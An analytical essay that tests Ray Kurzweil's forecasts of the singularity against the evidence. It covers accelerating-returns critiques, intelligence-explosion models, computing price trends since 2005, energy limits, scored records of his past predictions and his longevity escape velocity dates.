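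Lists of milestones can be biased without anyone cheating. People remember recent events in more detail than remote ones, so almost any list of great events will have shorter gaps towards the end. Using thirteen lists does not help much if they all have the same bias. The criticism weakens the grand version of the law and Modis's S-curve equally, because both use the same milestones. It weakens the two forecasts much less, because Kurzweil calculated them from the prices and speeds of actual computers, which are far less a matter of opinion.

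### The complexity brake

Kurzweil's timetable for software relied on neuroscientists discovering how the brain works. In 2011 Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and Mark Greaves argued in *MIT Technology Review* that progress in this kind of research slows as it advances, because the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. Allen and Greaves called this the "complexity brake". They wrote that understanding the brain's structure was "getting harder as we learn more", in a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011).

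AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* sets out Allen's argument about 2045. People could get the software for human-level AI by understanding the brain in detail, duplicating brains, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen thought a detailed understanding of the brain was unlikely by 2045 unless science sped up massively.

Kurzweil had already answered this objection in his 2006 response to Kelly. He argued that the genome contains the instructions for building a brain, and estimated that it would compress to between 30 and 100 million bytes once the repetition was removed. In his account, the finished brain is about a billion times more complex than that because growth applies the same instructions repeatedly, with random variation. On this view, the variety that neuroscientists find comes mostly from a fairly short set of instructions, and they only need to learn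 those instructions.

The genome's byte count is a fair guide to how much information there is to find, but a poor guide to how hard it is to find. A short recipe can be very difficult to work out from the finished dish, and the genome works only inside a living cell, whose chemistry the byte count leaves out. Kurzweil expected the principles of several hundred brain regions to be known within about twenty years of 2006, which is about now.

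AI companies built their systems from scratch rather than copying the brain, so the difficulty of neuroscience matters little to whether AI matches people by 2029. It matters more to the merger of people and AI that Kurzweil now calls the singularity, because a device that exchanges thoughts with the neocortex has to work with the brain as it is.

Progress may also slow in any field, not only brain research, because good ideas get harder to find once researchers have found the easy ones. Thorstad gives the example of medicine, where a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s.

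### Whether more computing means more intelligence

The AI researcher Toby Walsh thought in 2016 that machines would surpass human intelligence in 30 or 40 years, but he doubts that their intelligence would then grow at a runaway pace. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) starts with Vernor Vinge's idea that a dog would be unlikely to play chess even if it thought faster, since speed helps only a mind that can already do the task.

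Walsh also points out that a system could improve itself forever without passing a fixed limit. If it starts at 100 points and gains 50, then 25, then 12.5, with each gain half the last, it will never pass 200. Faster computers also help little with some problems, because the work grows too quickly as the problem gets larger. If adding one item doubles the work, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more items. Walsh accepts that programs often find good shortcuts for such problems, but expects some to remain too hard even for a superhuman intelligence.

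Another argument, which Walsh considers one of his strongest, is that being good at a task is different from being able to improve how you learn tasks. Neural networks had become much better at recognising speech, he wrote, but this had not made them any better at designing neural networks. That example is now out of date. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) lists cases in which AI has found a more efficient way to multiply matrices, helped write the code for new AI systems, and run experiments to improve them. Walsh's distinction still holds, because none of these cases shows that improvements lead to further improvements fast enough to cause runaway growth.

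Thorstad doubts that intelligence grows in proportion to hardware. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, so proportional growth would have made computers 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, which he thinks few people would accept. He cites work by Thompson and colleagues, who found that performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling improved only linearly while computing power grew exponentially. Donoho found the returns to making AI models larger about as bad as any he had seen in empirical science, and predicted that nobody would be able to afford many more rounds of enlargement.

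How serious this objection is depends on the scale, as Walsh notes, because exponential growth looks linear on a logarithmic scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, with every 400 points multiplying a player's odds against a given opponent by about ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Thorstad invited defenders to produce a plausible measure that grows exponentially, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, now has a candidate. It measures the length of the tasks that a model can complete half the time, where length is how long a skilled person would need. On METR's software and research tasks, this length has doubled every four to seven months. Although it doesn't measure intelligence in general, it comes closer to doing so than a transistor count does.

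A poor choice of scale can also make progress look slower than it is. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that AI research has run into diminishing returns, because annual gains on the MMLU test fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending on research and development rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. But MMLU is a multiple-choice exam with a maximum score of 100 per cent, so gains have to shrink as models approach the top, regardless of how fast their abilities are improving.

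Kurzweil also replies to Kelly that smooth growth can have sudden consequences. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 to 80,000 nodes, only a few thousand scientists cared. Its later growth from 10 million to 80 million nodes followed the same curve but changed the world. AI could likewise improve steadily for decades and become transformative only when it passed some useful level. This is a good reason to expect large effects from AI, but it does not show that intelligence would accelerate.

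The sceptics' evidence suggests that performance rises with the logarithm of computing power. If so, ordinary exponential growth in computing produces linear progress. The double exponential growth in Kurzweil's 2005 book would produce exponential progress, because taking the logarithm removes only one of the two exponentials. The price curve in his 2024 book no longer shows double exponential growth, so on the sceptics' assumption his latest data imply steady progress without acceleration.

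### AI that improves AI

I. J. Good's intelligence explosion is another source of the acceleration. Hutter gives a simple version that goes back to the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff. Suppose engineers take two years to double the speed of computers, and then AIs running on those computers take over the engineering. The AIs' first doubling takes two years, after which they think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. All the AIs' doublings, however many there are, fit into four years.

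The weak point is the assumption that every doubling needs the same amount of thought. The philosopher David Chalmers made a similar assumption in 2010 when he proposed that a gain in intelligence always brings an equally large gain in skill at designing intelligent machines. As evidence, he compared Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person, who would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one example from the start of the field, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design computers.

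But discoveries can get harder without stopping an explosion. Imagine an AI that does all the research on its own software, using a fixed stock of computers. Each time the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers supply twice as much research labour. Suppose the first doubling takes a year. If the next needs exactly twice as much work, it also takes a year. If it needs only 1.8 times as much work, it takes 10 per cent less time, and if it needs 2.2 times as much, it takes 10 per cent longer. Repeating this at every step gives these times:

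| Total improvement | Each doubling needs 1.8 times the work of the last | 2 times | 2.2 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-fold | 4.1 years | 5 years | 6.1 years |
| About a thousandfold | 6.5 years | 10 years | 16 years |
| About a millionfold | 8.8 years | 20 years | 57 years |
| About a billionfold | 9.6 years | 30 years | 164 years |

Research gets harder in all three columns. At 1.8, the doublings come so close together that the model reaches infinity after ten years, while at 2.2 progress keeps slowing down. Thorstad correctly warns that even a small decline in research productivity becomes very large over many cycles, but the supply of researchers also compounds, and the outcome depends on whether it grows faster than productivity falls. It would be hard to tell early on which column matched the real world, since the first five doublings take four years at 1.8 and six at 2.2.

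This route avoids some of the objections to Kurzweil's law. The computers in the example never get cheaper, so it would not matter if chips had reached the top of their S-curve. Nor would it matter who chose the milestones or how well anyone understood the brain. The general form of the complexity brake still applies, because it determines whether the figure is 1.8 or 2.2. It also matters what better software achieves, since an AI that is only faster may be no better at the hardest parts of research.

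Thorstad also points out that bottlenecks limit how much AI can speed up a process. If nine-tenths of the work gets faster and the last tenth takes as long as before, the whole process can never go more than ten times faster. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models this by separating how much research an AI gets out of a given amount of computing from the share of research tasks it can do at all. He argues that many copies of a mediocre AI would not add up to one outstanding AI researcher, just as no number of first-year computer science students would.

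Tadepalli asks how many times the range of tasks and efficiency each double when total research effort doubles. An explosion requires both answers to be above one. The 1.8 column in the table corresponds to about 1.18, and the 2.2 column to about 0.88. From data on recent AI progress, he estimates 3.45 for the range of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency. These estimates are very uncertain, and the 95 per cent interval for efficiency is 0.45 to 2.52. He ran the model many times with values drawn from these ranges, and an explosion happened in 49 per cent of the runs.

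That is close to even odds, and the rate of efficiency progress alone accounts for 45 per cent of the uncertainty. Estimates of that rate differ by a factor of about ten. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* similarly criticises the data behind this line of research and calls for experiments to measure the returns directly.

Tadepalli's model also leaves out the computing power that researchers need to train new systems and test ideas. If computing power were the real limit, adding more AI researchers would only make them wait longer for their experiments. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) replies that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient and could continue to do so. These efficiency gains could plausibly continue for a while, but it is less clear that they would last for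 twenty or thirty doublings in a row.

Time could limit progress even if computing power did not. Ord shows that progress cannot become infinite at any date unless the time it takes one generation of AI to produce the next shrinks rapidly towards zero. In the 1.8 column, the thirtieth doubling takes about 17 days. If training and testing a new system could not take less than a month, the acceleration would fail well before the model reached infinity. Ord also finds that other recent models leave out growth like that in Kurzweil's 2005 equations, which is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite.

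Neither limit would make an explosion harmless or small. Ord expects any real process to level off eventually, but AI could improve by many orders of magnitude first. Progress might also speed up a great deal without an explosion. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* distinguishes the initial jump in pace, when AI takes over the research, from whether the pace then rises or falls. If returns are slightly below one, progress could still be very fast for several years before it slows.

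None of these models yields a date of 2045. The timing depends on when AI can do most AI research, and if the returns are high enough, an intelligence explosion could follow within years. It would not necessarily include people. Hutter argues that a brain connected to computers could take part for a time, but that only the artificial part could keep growing. The biological part has a fixed capacity and would eventually become superfluous. So even if an intelligence explosion happened much as Good described it, Kurzweil's merger could be only a brief stage before minds that are no longer human.

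## Computing prices since 2005 against the forecast

Computing has become far cheaper since 2005, but not as cheap as Kurzweil predicted. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, Kurzweil's curve reaches 10¹⁶ calculations per second (cps) per $1,000 in about 2023. The latest figure Kurzweil gave Science Friday in 2024 was 135 billion cps per dollar, or 1.35 × 10¹⁴ per $1,000. That is about one-eightieth of the curve's value for 2023, and the curve reaches that level in 2017.

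### The gap in 2023

Most of the gap opened after the 2005 book appeared. In the 2024 book, Kurzweil writes that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power in 2023 as in 2005, after inflation. The curve rises about 220,000-fold over those 18 years, so growth fell short by a factor of 20. The remaining factor of four already existed in 2005. Working back from the 2023 figure gives 1.2 × 10¹⁰ cps per $1,000 for 2005, compared with 4.9 × 10¹⁰ on the curve. Inflation explains some of that difference, because the new figures are in 2023 dollars, which buy about a third less than 2005 dollars did.

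The 2023 figure also depends on what Kurzweil counted. *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), an essay marking the 2005 book's twentieth anniversary, identifies the last machine in the 2024 book's appendix as Google's TPU v5e, a chip designed for neural networks. Its highest speed, 393 trillion calculations per second, is for 8-bit numbers, which can take only 256 different values. Scientific computing usually needs 32 or 64 bits, which takes much more circuitry, but a calculation counts the same in cps whatever the length of the numbers.

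*Super-exponential versus exponential growth in compute price*, a LessWrong forum post that defends the 2005 curve, shows how much the number format matters. On Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, $1,000 buys 6.5 × 10¹³ cps with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit ones. Both figures use the highest speeds Nvidia quotes, which are for networks in which half the numbers are zeros that the chip can skip.

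The price is uncertain too. If Kurzweil used the 8-bit speed, his figure implies that a TPU v5e cost about $2,900. The LessWrong post estimates $4,730, partly from hourly rental rates, which gives 8.3 × 10¹³ cps per $1,000. Neither is an ordinary purchase price, because Google rented these chips out and, as the research group Epoch AI points out, did not sell them directly. Kurzweil probably derived his price from rental rates as well. If so, it depends on how many hours of rental he treated as equivalent to buying the chip and on which rate he used. SemiAnalysis' *TPUv5e* discusses both list prices and discounts.

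None of these choices closes the gap. The five entries in the LessWrong table fall short of the curve by factors of about 80 to 210. Specialised hardware can't make up the difference either, since Kurzweil had already counted on neural-network circuits like the TPU.

### How fast prices have fallen

Kurzweil's current doubling time of about 16 months is consistent with his 11,200-fold gain, since 13.5 doublings in 18 years give a gain of about 11,600. But he also told Science Friday that computing in the cloud "gets twice as fast every year for the same money", which is inconsistent with both figures, because doubling every year since 2005 would have produced a 262,000-fold gain.

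His other figures suggest fairly steady growth. The 2024 book gives a 2.8-billion-fold gain between 1969 and 2016, or one doubling every 18 months, and a 1.6-trillion-fold gain since 1959, or one every 19 months. The pace has picked up only slightly since 2005, if at all. On the old curve, the doubling time would have fallen to 11 months by 2023.

Kurzweil had some reason to expect acceleration when he wrote the 2005 book. *Halfway to the Singularity* cites estimates by Martin Hilbert and Priscila López that the world's total computing capacity grew 42-fold from 1986 to 1993, 81-fold from 1993 to 2000 and 130-fold from 2000 to 2007. But at about the time the book came out, smaller transistors stopped using proportionately less power. The resulting heat kept clock speeds from rising, and later gains came mainly from doing more calculations at once.

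The investor Steve Jurvetson, who extended Kurzweil's chart in *The Moore's Law Update for 128 Years* (2024), thinks the trend is intact and will last another 20 years. His chart covers a 10²¹-fold improvement, an average of one doubling every 22 months. It shows only the best machines, and Jurvetson says thousands of others lie below the line, including everything Intel has made in the past 15 years. The record passed first to graphics chips (GPUs) and then to chips built only for AI. This partly supports Kurzweil's claim that a new technology takes over when an old one stalls, although all these chips are still integrated circuits.

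Independent measurements mostly give slower rates than Kurzweil's 16-month doubling time, which is equivalent to growth of 68 per cent a year. Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49 per cent more computing performance each year since 2023, with a 90 per cent interval of 36 to 66 per cent. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* covers GPUs released from 2006 onwards. AI Impacts' *Recent trend in the cost of computing*, which uses data up to early 2017, found the slowest growth.

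| Measurement | Period | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's 2005 curve | 2005–2023 | 12 months |
| Kurzweil in 2024, best machines | 2005–2023 | 16 months |
| Epoch AI, all AI chips sold | 2023–2025 | 21 months |
| Epoch AI, GPUs used for AI | From 2010 | 25 months |
| Epoch AI, GPUs in general | 2006–2021 | 30 months |
| AI Impacts, 95th percentile of hardware | To early 2017 | 44 months |

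The rates differ partly because Kurzweil tracks only the record holder, while Epoch AI's newest series averages everything sold. Epoch AI also multiplies each chip's speed by the number of bits it handles, so speed gained by switching to shorter numbers doesn't count as progress. If the best machine of 2005 used 32-bit numbers, two of Kurzweil's thirteen and a half doublings came from cutting them to eight bits, and the others took about 19 months each. Chipmakers can get at most three more doublings this way, because halving eight bits three times leaves one.

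Profit margins also affect the figures. Google's TPU v6e appears to offer two and a half times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's latest chip in the data, but Google pays roughly what its chips cost to make, while Nvidia's customers also pay for Nvidia's profit. Epoch AI's three-year window is short, and price-performance within it rose by only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell generation took over. But a longer comparison gives much the same average. Nvidia's GB300 delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 did in 2016, again one doubling every 21 months.

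### What the slower rates mean for 2045

At one doubling every 16 months, $1,000 would buy about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ calculations per second (cps) in 2045. Kurzweil's 2005 curve predicts 2.4 × 10²⁴ cps for that year, nearly 200,000 times as much. It reaches 1.3 × 10¹⁹ cps by 2032. Epoch AI's rate, starting from the average chip sold at the end of 2025, gives about 3.6 × 10¹⁷ cps for $1,000 in 2045.

We can use these figures to price the merger that Kurzweil now calls the singularity. Extending one mind a millionfold would take 10²² cps if a brain does 10¹⁶, his 2005 estimate, or 10²⁰ if a brain does 10¹⁴, the figure he had before rounding up.

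| Price trend | Cost of a millionfold extension in 2045, brain at 10¹⁴ cps | Brain at 10¹⁶ cps |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's 2005 curve | 4 cents | $4 |
| Kurzweil's 2024 rate | $8,000 | $800,000 |
| Epoch AI's rate | $280,000 | $28 million |

On the old curve the hardware would be almost free. Equipping ten billion people at $800,000 each would cost more than sixty times what the world now produces in a year. At $8,000 each, the total would be $80 trillion, which the world could conceivably pay over a decade or two. People could also share machines in the cloud to avoid paying for capacity while they sleep. But these prices cover only the hardware. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts servers at 60 per cent of the total cost of owning a large AI data centre, so the full bill would be about two-thirds higher.

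The forecast looks less accurate under the older definition of the singularity. With Kurzweil's $1 trillion of annual spending, his 2023 figure and his current doubling time, a year's new machines would not reach a billion times the capacity of all human brains until about 2076. At Epoch AI's rate, they would reach it in the early 2090s.

*Halfway to the Singularity* gives an even more pessimistic forecast, that $1,000 will buy only 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ cps in 2045. That looks too low. Google's TPU v6e already provides about 4.5 × 10¹⁴ cps per $1,000 at Google's cost, and two years of growth at Epoch AI's rate would raise that figure to 10¹⁵.

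### Whether spending and better algorithms make up the difference

AI companies have compensated for slower improvement in hardware by buying much more of it. The computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. If chips improved by a factor of 1.5 a year, larger budgets and longer training runs must account for the remaining factor of 3.4. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The total power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

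With this spending, one of Kurzweil's milestones could still be reached close to his date. He expected the computers produced in a single year to match the combined capacity of all living human brains, 10²⁶ calculations per second, in the early 2030s. By Epoch AI's figures, buyers spent about $60 billion on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025. Those chips could do about 10²² 8-bit calculations per second, the equivalent of a million brains on his estimate. If the computing capacity sold kept growing 2.5-fold a year, annual production would reach 10²⁶ in about 2034. By then, however, the world would be spending some $20 trillion a year on AI chips, about a sixth of everything it now produces. If spending were held at Kurzweil's $1 trillion, production would reach 10²⁶ in about 2042.

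Better algorithms also reduce the computing a task needs. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that improvements in training methods and data make models about three times cheaper to develop each year. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* argues that the rate is far higher for models catching up with abilities that others already have. With estimates this far apart, it is unclear to what extent better software can make up for any shortfall in hardware.

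The price of using AI has fallen faster than the price of chips. In September 2026, David Roodman and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given score on a standard test was falling 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall at five- to tenfold a year, and cites another study that found 24.5-fold on one set of mathematics problems and only 3.2-fold on another. An earlier estimate by Epoch AI ranged from ninefold to 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. All these rates are well above the 1.5-fold improvement a year in chips.

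If the 13-fold figure is right, factors other than cheaper chips account for a nearly ninefold fall in price. Developers train small models to do what only large ones could before, engineers run the same model on fewer machines, and competition reduces profit margins. Measured in halvings of the price, cheaper chips account for less than a sixth of the fall.

These falling prices apply to scores that some model has already reached. *The Price of Progress* also finds that running the most advanced models has become more expensive. The price of last year's abilities can therefore fall steeply while the cost of the best available AI rises, and the 2029 forecast is about the best available AI.

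For the 2029 forecast, higher spending and better algorithms have probably more than made up for the shortfall in hardware. Training compute has grown fivefold a year, while Kurzweil's curve required computing per dollar only to about double each year. The comparison is much less favourable for 2045, because spending can't keep multiplying for two decades. Eleven years of threefold annual gains in algorithms could in theory offset a 200,000-fold hardware shortfall alone. But Kurzweil's figure of 10¹⁶ cps is already based on software about as efficient as the brain. If today's AI is less efficient, some of the gains will only bring it up to that level.

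### Electricity, memory and chips

Power may become a tighter limit than price. Epoch AI found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2025, while their cost and power needs doubled every year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that if this continued, the largest one in 2030 would cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts, about the output of nine nuclear reactors. The paper identifies power as the main constraint.

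Extending one person's mind a millionfold would take roughly seven data centres like the one Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, and nearly 8 gigawatts of electricity. This assumes that the brain does 10¹⁶ calculations per second. Epoch AI estimates that the New Carlisle data centre has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s and a capacity of 1.1 gigawatts. An H100 does about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit calculations per second when it can't skip zeros.

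Hardware will use less energy per calculation by 2045, but perhaps not enough less. If performance grows 2.5-fold each year while power use doubles, efficiency improves by 25 per cent a year. After 19 years at that rate, one extended mind would still need more than 100 megawatts. At five cents a kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost around $50 million a year, about sixty times the $800,000 price of the hardware. If the brain performs only 10¹⁴ cps, the bill would be about $500,000 a year. Designers would no doubt put more effort into efficiency if electricity cost that much more than chips, but a falling price per calculation does not ensure that energy efficiency will improve as quickly.

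When Science Friday asked Kurzweil about energy in 2024, he said that solar and wind power were doubling every four years and could meet all our needs in about ten years. He added that the Earth receives 10,000 times more sunlight than we need. This is a reasonable answer to the worry that energy will run out, but it does not address how quickly electricity can reach a particular site. Supply that doubles every four years also falls behind demand that doubles every year.

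The International Energy Agency expects much slower growth for data centres as a whole. Its *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 projects that their electricity use will double to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies, as Asianet Newsable (2026) reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. AI facilities account for about three-quarters of the projected increase, or some 375 terawatt-hours a year. Forty data centres the size of New Carlisle would use roughly that much at full power. According to the same article, the agency finds that grid connection delays and shortages of memory, power equipment and chip packaging are holding back growth.

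The shortage of memory is a problem for Kurzweil's measure of progress, calculations per dollar, which doesn't account for memory. A chip can calculate only as fast as data reaches it, and Epoch AI found that memory in its sample of GPUs doubled only about every four years. Blockworks' *Friday Charts* reported in July 2026 that the price of DRAM, the main type of computer memory, had risen tenfold in a year.

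Measuring only raw speed can also miss improvements. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* introduced an index that rates chips on memory and on communication between chips as well as raw speed. By that measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for raw computing capacity.

### What prices can show about intelligence

The best evidence that cheap computing leads to smarter machines is the history of neural networks. Kurzweil recalls visiting the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt in 1964 and seeing his Perceptron, a single-layer network that could recognise printed letters but failed when their size or font changed. Rosenblatt thought more layers would solve the problem, though he had not tried it. For decades, networks with many layers needed more computing power and training data than researchers had. They became practical in the mid-2010s,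 after price-performance had improved by a factor of billions, and today's AI is built on them.

Researchers who wrote explicit rules instead of training neural networks had the same cheap computers but got much less from them. In 1984 Douglas Lenat began Cyc, a project to write down common sense as millions of such rules. Kurzweil argues that such systems hit a "complexity ceiling", because each new rule can conflict with existing ones. Someone in 1984 who knew all future computing prices could have worked out when large neural networks would become affordable, but not that they would succeed where Cyc struggled.

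The price record is a weak test of the 2029 forecast. At Kurzweil's current rate, $1,000 will not buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second until about 2031, and at Epoch AI's rate not until about 2036. If AI matches people by 2029, it will do so before $1,000 buys that much computing, although Kurzweil expected the hardware milestone to come first.

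## How his earlier predictions turned out

Kurzweil has long offered his record as a reason to believe his forecasts. In the questions and answers for his 2005 book, he accepted that many predictions by other futurists had turned out badly, but said he had been making accurate ones for over twenty years because he worked from a sound theory of how technology evolves. By his own count, he is right 86 per cent of the time. Other people who have scored his predictions put the figure between 7 and 42 per cent.

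### The scorecards

*The Age of Spiritual Machines*, the 1999 book that contains the original 2029 forecast, also describes life in 2009 and 2019. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) reviewed 147 of its predictions for 2009. He judged 115 entirely correct and another 12 "essentially correct", meaning that he expected them to come true within a year or two. Together, these 127 make up 86 per cent of the total. He called 17 partly correct and three wrong.

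Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, was dissatisfied with the ratings he found online and organised his own. In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), he first scored ten randomly chosen predictions and found five true to some extent, four false to some extent and one that he could not classify. He then recruited nine volunteers and gave them 172 statements to rate as true, weakly true, impossible to decide, weakly false or false. Of their ratings, 42 per cent were true or weakly true and 46 per cent were false or weakly false. A separate group, from a volunteering site called Youtopia, was harsher, with 30 per cent of its ratings true or weakly true and 57 per cent false or weakly false.

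In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with the book's predictions for 2019. This time 34 volunteers made 3,078 ratings of 105 statements, and the results were much worse. Half the ratings were "false" and another 15 per cent "weakly false", while only 24 per cent were on the true side. The volunteers agreed unanimously on five statements, which they rated false. All five were about virtual reality or lifelike contact at a distance. The best score went to a prediction that the human underclass would still be an issue. The second-best went to a prediction that was more impressive to have made in 1999, that people would use near-unbreakable encryption but privacy would remain a major issue because databases would record almost everything they did.

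Kurzweil's lowest score comes from Dan Luu, a programmer who compared the records of several futurists in 2022. After seeing other writers repeat the 86 per cent figure, Luu checked a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions that one of them had cited and found 7 per cent accurate. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3 per cent and the futurist Patrick Dixon 10, which makes Kurzweil fairly typical of the futurists Luu could score. The economist Bryan Caplan got 100 per cent, mostly by making very conservative predictions and betting against other people's rash ones. Someone can therefore score highly just by avoiding risky predictions, which Kurzweil did not do.

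| Judges | Predictions | On the true side | On the false side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2010 | 147 for 2009 | 86% | 2%, plus 12% partly correct |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers, 2013 | 172 for 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers, 2013 | From the same 172 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers, 2020 | 105 for 2019 | 24% | 65% |
| Luu, 2022 | Wikipedia's list | 7% | Not comparable |

### Why the scores differ so much

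Kurzweil gives himself credit for near misses, arguing that the 1999 book made its predictions by decade, not by year. For example, he predicted that a top supercomputer would perform 20 quadrillion operations a second by 2009. He said this was only a few years off, because IBM was building such a machine for 2012. But he also noted that IBM's machine would be nearly eight times as fast as the record holder at the time of his review, so a year after the deadline the prediction was still off by a factor of about eight. When a quantity grows exponentially, a small error in the date means a large error in the quantity, so a forecaster can report whichever error makes the prediction look better.

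Kurzweil has explained how he would apply the same standard to the 2029 forecast. In a film he made about the singularity, an AI called Ramona fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes it in 2033. He accepts that he would lose his bet with Mitch Kapor if that happened, but argues that his vision would still have been essentially correct, because his critics think he is wrong by decades or centuries. This is a fair reply to those critics, but it doesn't much help someone who wants to know what to expect by 2029.

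Vague wording also helps Kurzweil count his predictions as correct. He predicted that most portable computers would have no keyboard, and marked this correct by counting music players and cameras as portable computers. He also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. He got close to a dozen by counting the printer on the desk, and added that chips with several cores would soon bring the total above a dozen.

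Other people sometimes retell Kurzweil's predictions in weaker forms that are easier to satisfy. USC's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) credits him with foreseeing that drones would be commonplace in military conflicts by 2009. In his own review, Kurzweil quotes a much stronger prediction, that unmanned aircraft would dominate warfare, and defends it by pointing to Afghanistan and Pakistan.

A generous reading can also turn a prediction into a description of something that has already happened. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* discusses a 2005 talk in which he said that computers would disappear by 2010. Read literally, this was wrong. If he meant that people would carry small devices that did a computer's work, it had already happened, since the Treo and BlackBerry smartphones both came out in 2002.

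The score also depends on how predictions are divided. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use by 2009, mainly for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first half false and the second half true, but questioned whether predicting ordinary roads deserved a point. A stricter judge would require both halves to be right and give no points. If a typical prediction has three independent parts, each with a 60 per cent chance of being right, scoring the parts separately gives an average of 60 per cent, while scoring whole predictions gives about 22 per cent.

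Many of the 147 predictions follow from computers getting smaller and cheaper, so they tend to succeed or fail together and don't amount to 147 separate tests. Nobody has a good way to work out what score a guesser would get on such a varied list, so it is hard to say how much skill any of these percentages represents.

Armstrong's volunteers were not ideal judges either. They may not have known about products that already existed, and uncharitable readers usually mark ambiguous predictions false. Still, they had less at stake than Kurzweil, and a score of 30 to 42 per cent seems about right for detailed predictions ten years ahead. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil is an acceptable forecaster but very poor at assessing himself. That weakness matters for his later forecasts because Luu found that more accurate forecasters tended to learn from their mistakes, and Kurzweil had little to learn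 from after finding only three mistakes in 147 predictions.

### A clear success and some misses

In *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, which he wrote in the 1980s, Kurzweil predicted that a computer would defeat the world chess champion by 1998. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in May 1997. The prediction named an event and a deadline, so it could be scored without stretching the meaning of any word. Chess also suited his method because faster hardware translated almost directly into better play. Deep Blue could examine about 200 million positions a second.

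His predictions from 2005 have been less accurate. He expected a $1,000 computer to match the processing power of a human brain by 2020, but at the recent pace of improvement that will not happen until the 2030s. He also expected "effective models for all of the brain" by the mid-2020s, which neuroscientists are still far from having. In 2024 they published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and a working model requires much more than a wiring diagram.

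He expected nanotechnology to mature in the 2020s, with cheap table-top devices that could make almost any product from raw materials. With three years of the decade left, no such device exists and nanobots are still hypothetical. In the 2024 book he predicts medical nanobots in the 2030s instead.

A reader who returned to *Assessing Kurzweil* in 2020 thought that Kurzweil tended to overestimate changes in hardware and biology and did much better on software. Kurzweil expected computers in 2019 to use carbon nanotube chips, but these had not replaced silicon. He also expected glasses that showed live captions and translation software that people used in ordinary conversation. Both had arrived only in the previous few years, and the reader doubted that anyone could have predicted them in 1999 by extending the trends in speech and translation software.

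This slightly supports the 2029 forecast, which is mostly about software. But it is one reader's impression, not a count, and Kurzweil had spent his career on speech recognition. Luu found that the accurate forecasters in his sample had deep knowledge of the fields they wrote about, so Kurzweil may be better at predicting speech recognition than medicine, where he has made his next big forecast.

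### Longevity escape velocity

Kurzweil expects people to reach longevity escape velocity by about 2032. From then on, medical progress would add at least a year to a person's remaining life expectancy for every year that passed. People could still die in accidents, but they would no longer get closer to dying of old age.

Kurzweil has long expected longevity escape velocity, the point at which people gain more than a year of life expectancy annually. In his 2001 essay, he wrote that they were gaining almost half a year annually and would be gaining more than a year "within ten years". According to Luu, his date by 2016 was 2029, which he also gave on the talk show StarTalk for people in touch with the technology. Jefferson Public Radio (2025) quotes his 2024 TED talk, in which he said "you lose a year, you get back four months". His 2024 book put escape velocity at around 2030 for "the most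 diligent and informed people". In a talk in Barcelona in March 2025, he moved the date to 2032. Business Today (2026) reported the same date in June, with a gain of about five months a year.

| Year of statement | Gain for each year lived | Date for gaining a full year |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Almost 6 months | By 2011 |
| 2016 | – | 2029 |
| 2024 | 4 months | Around 2030 |
| 2025 | Up to 4 months | 2032 |
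| 2026 | About 5 months | 2032 |

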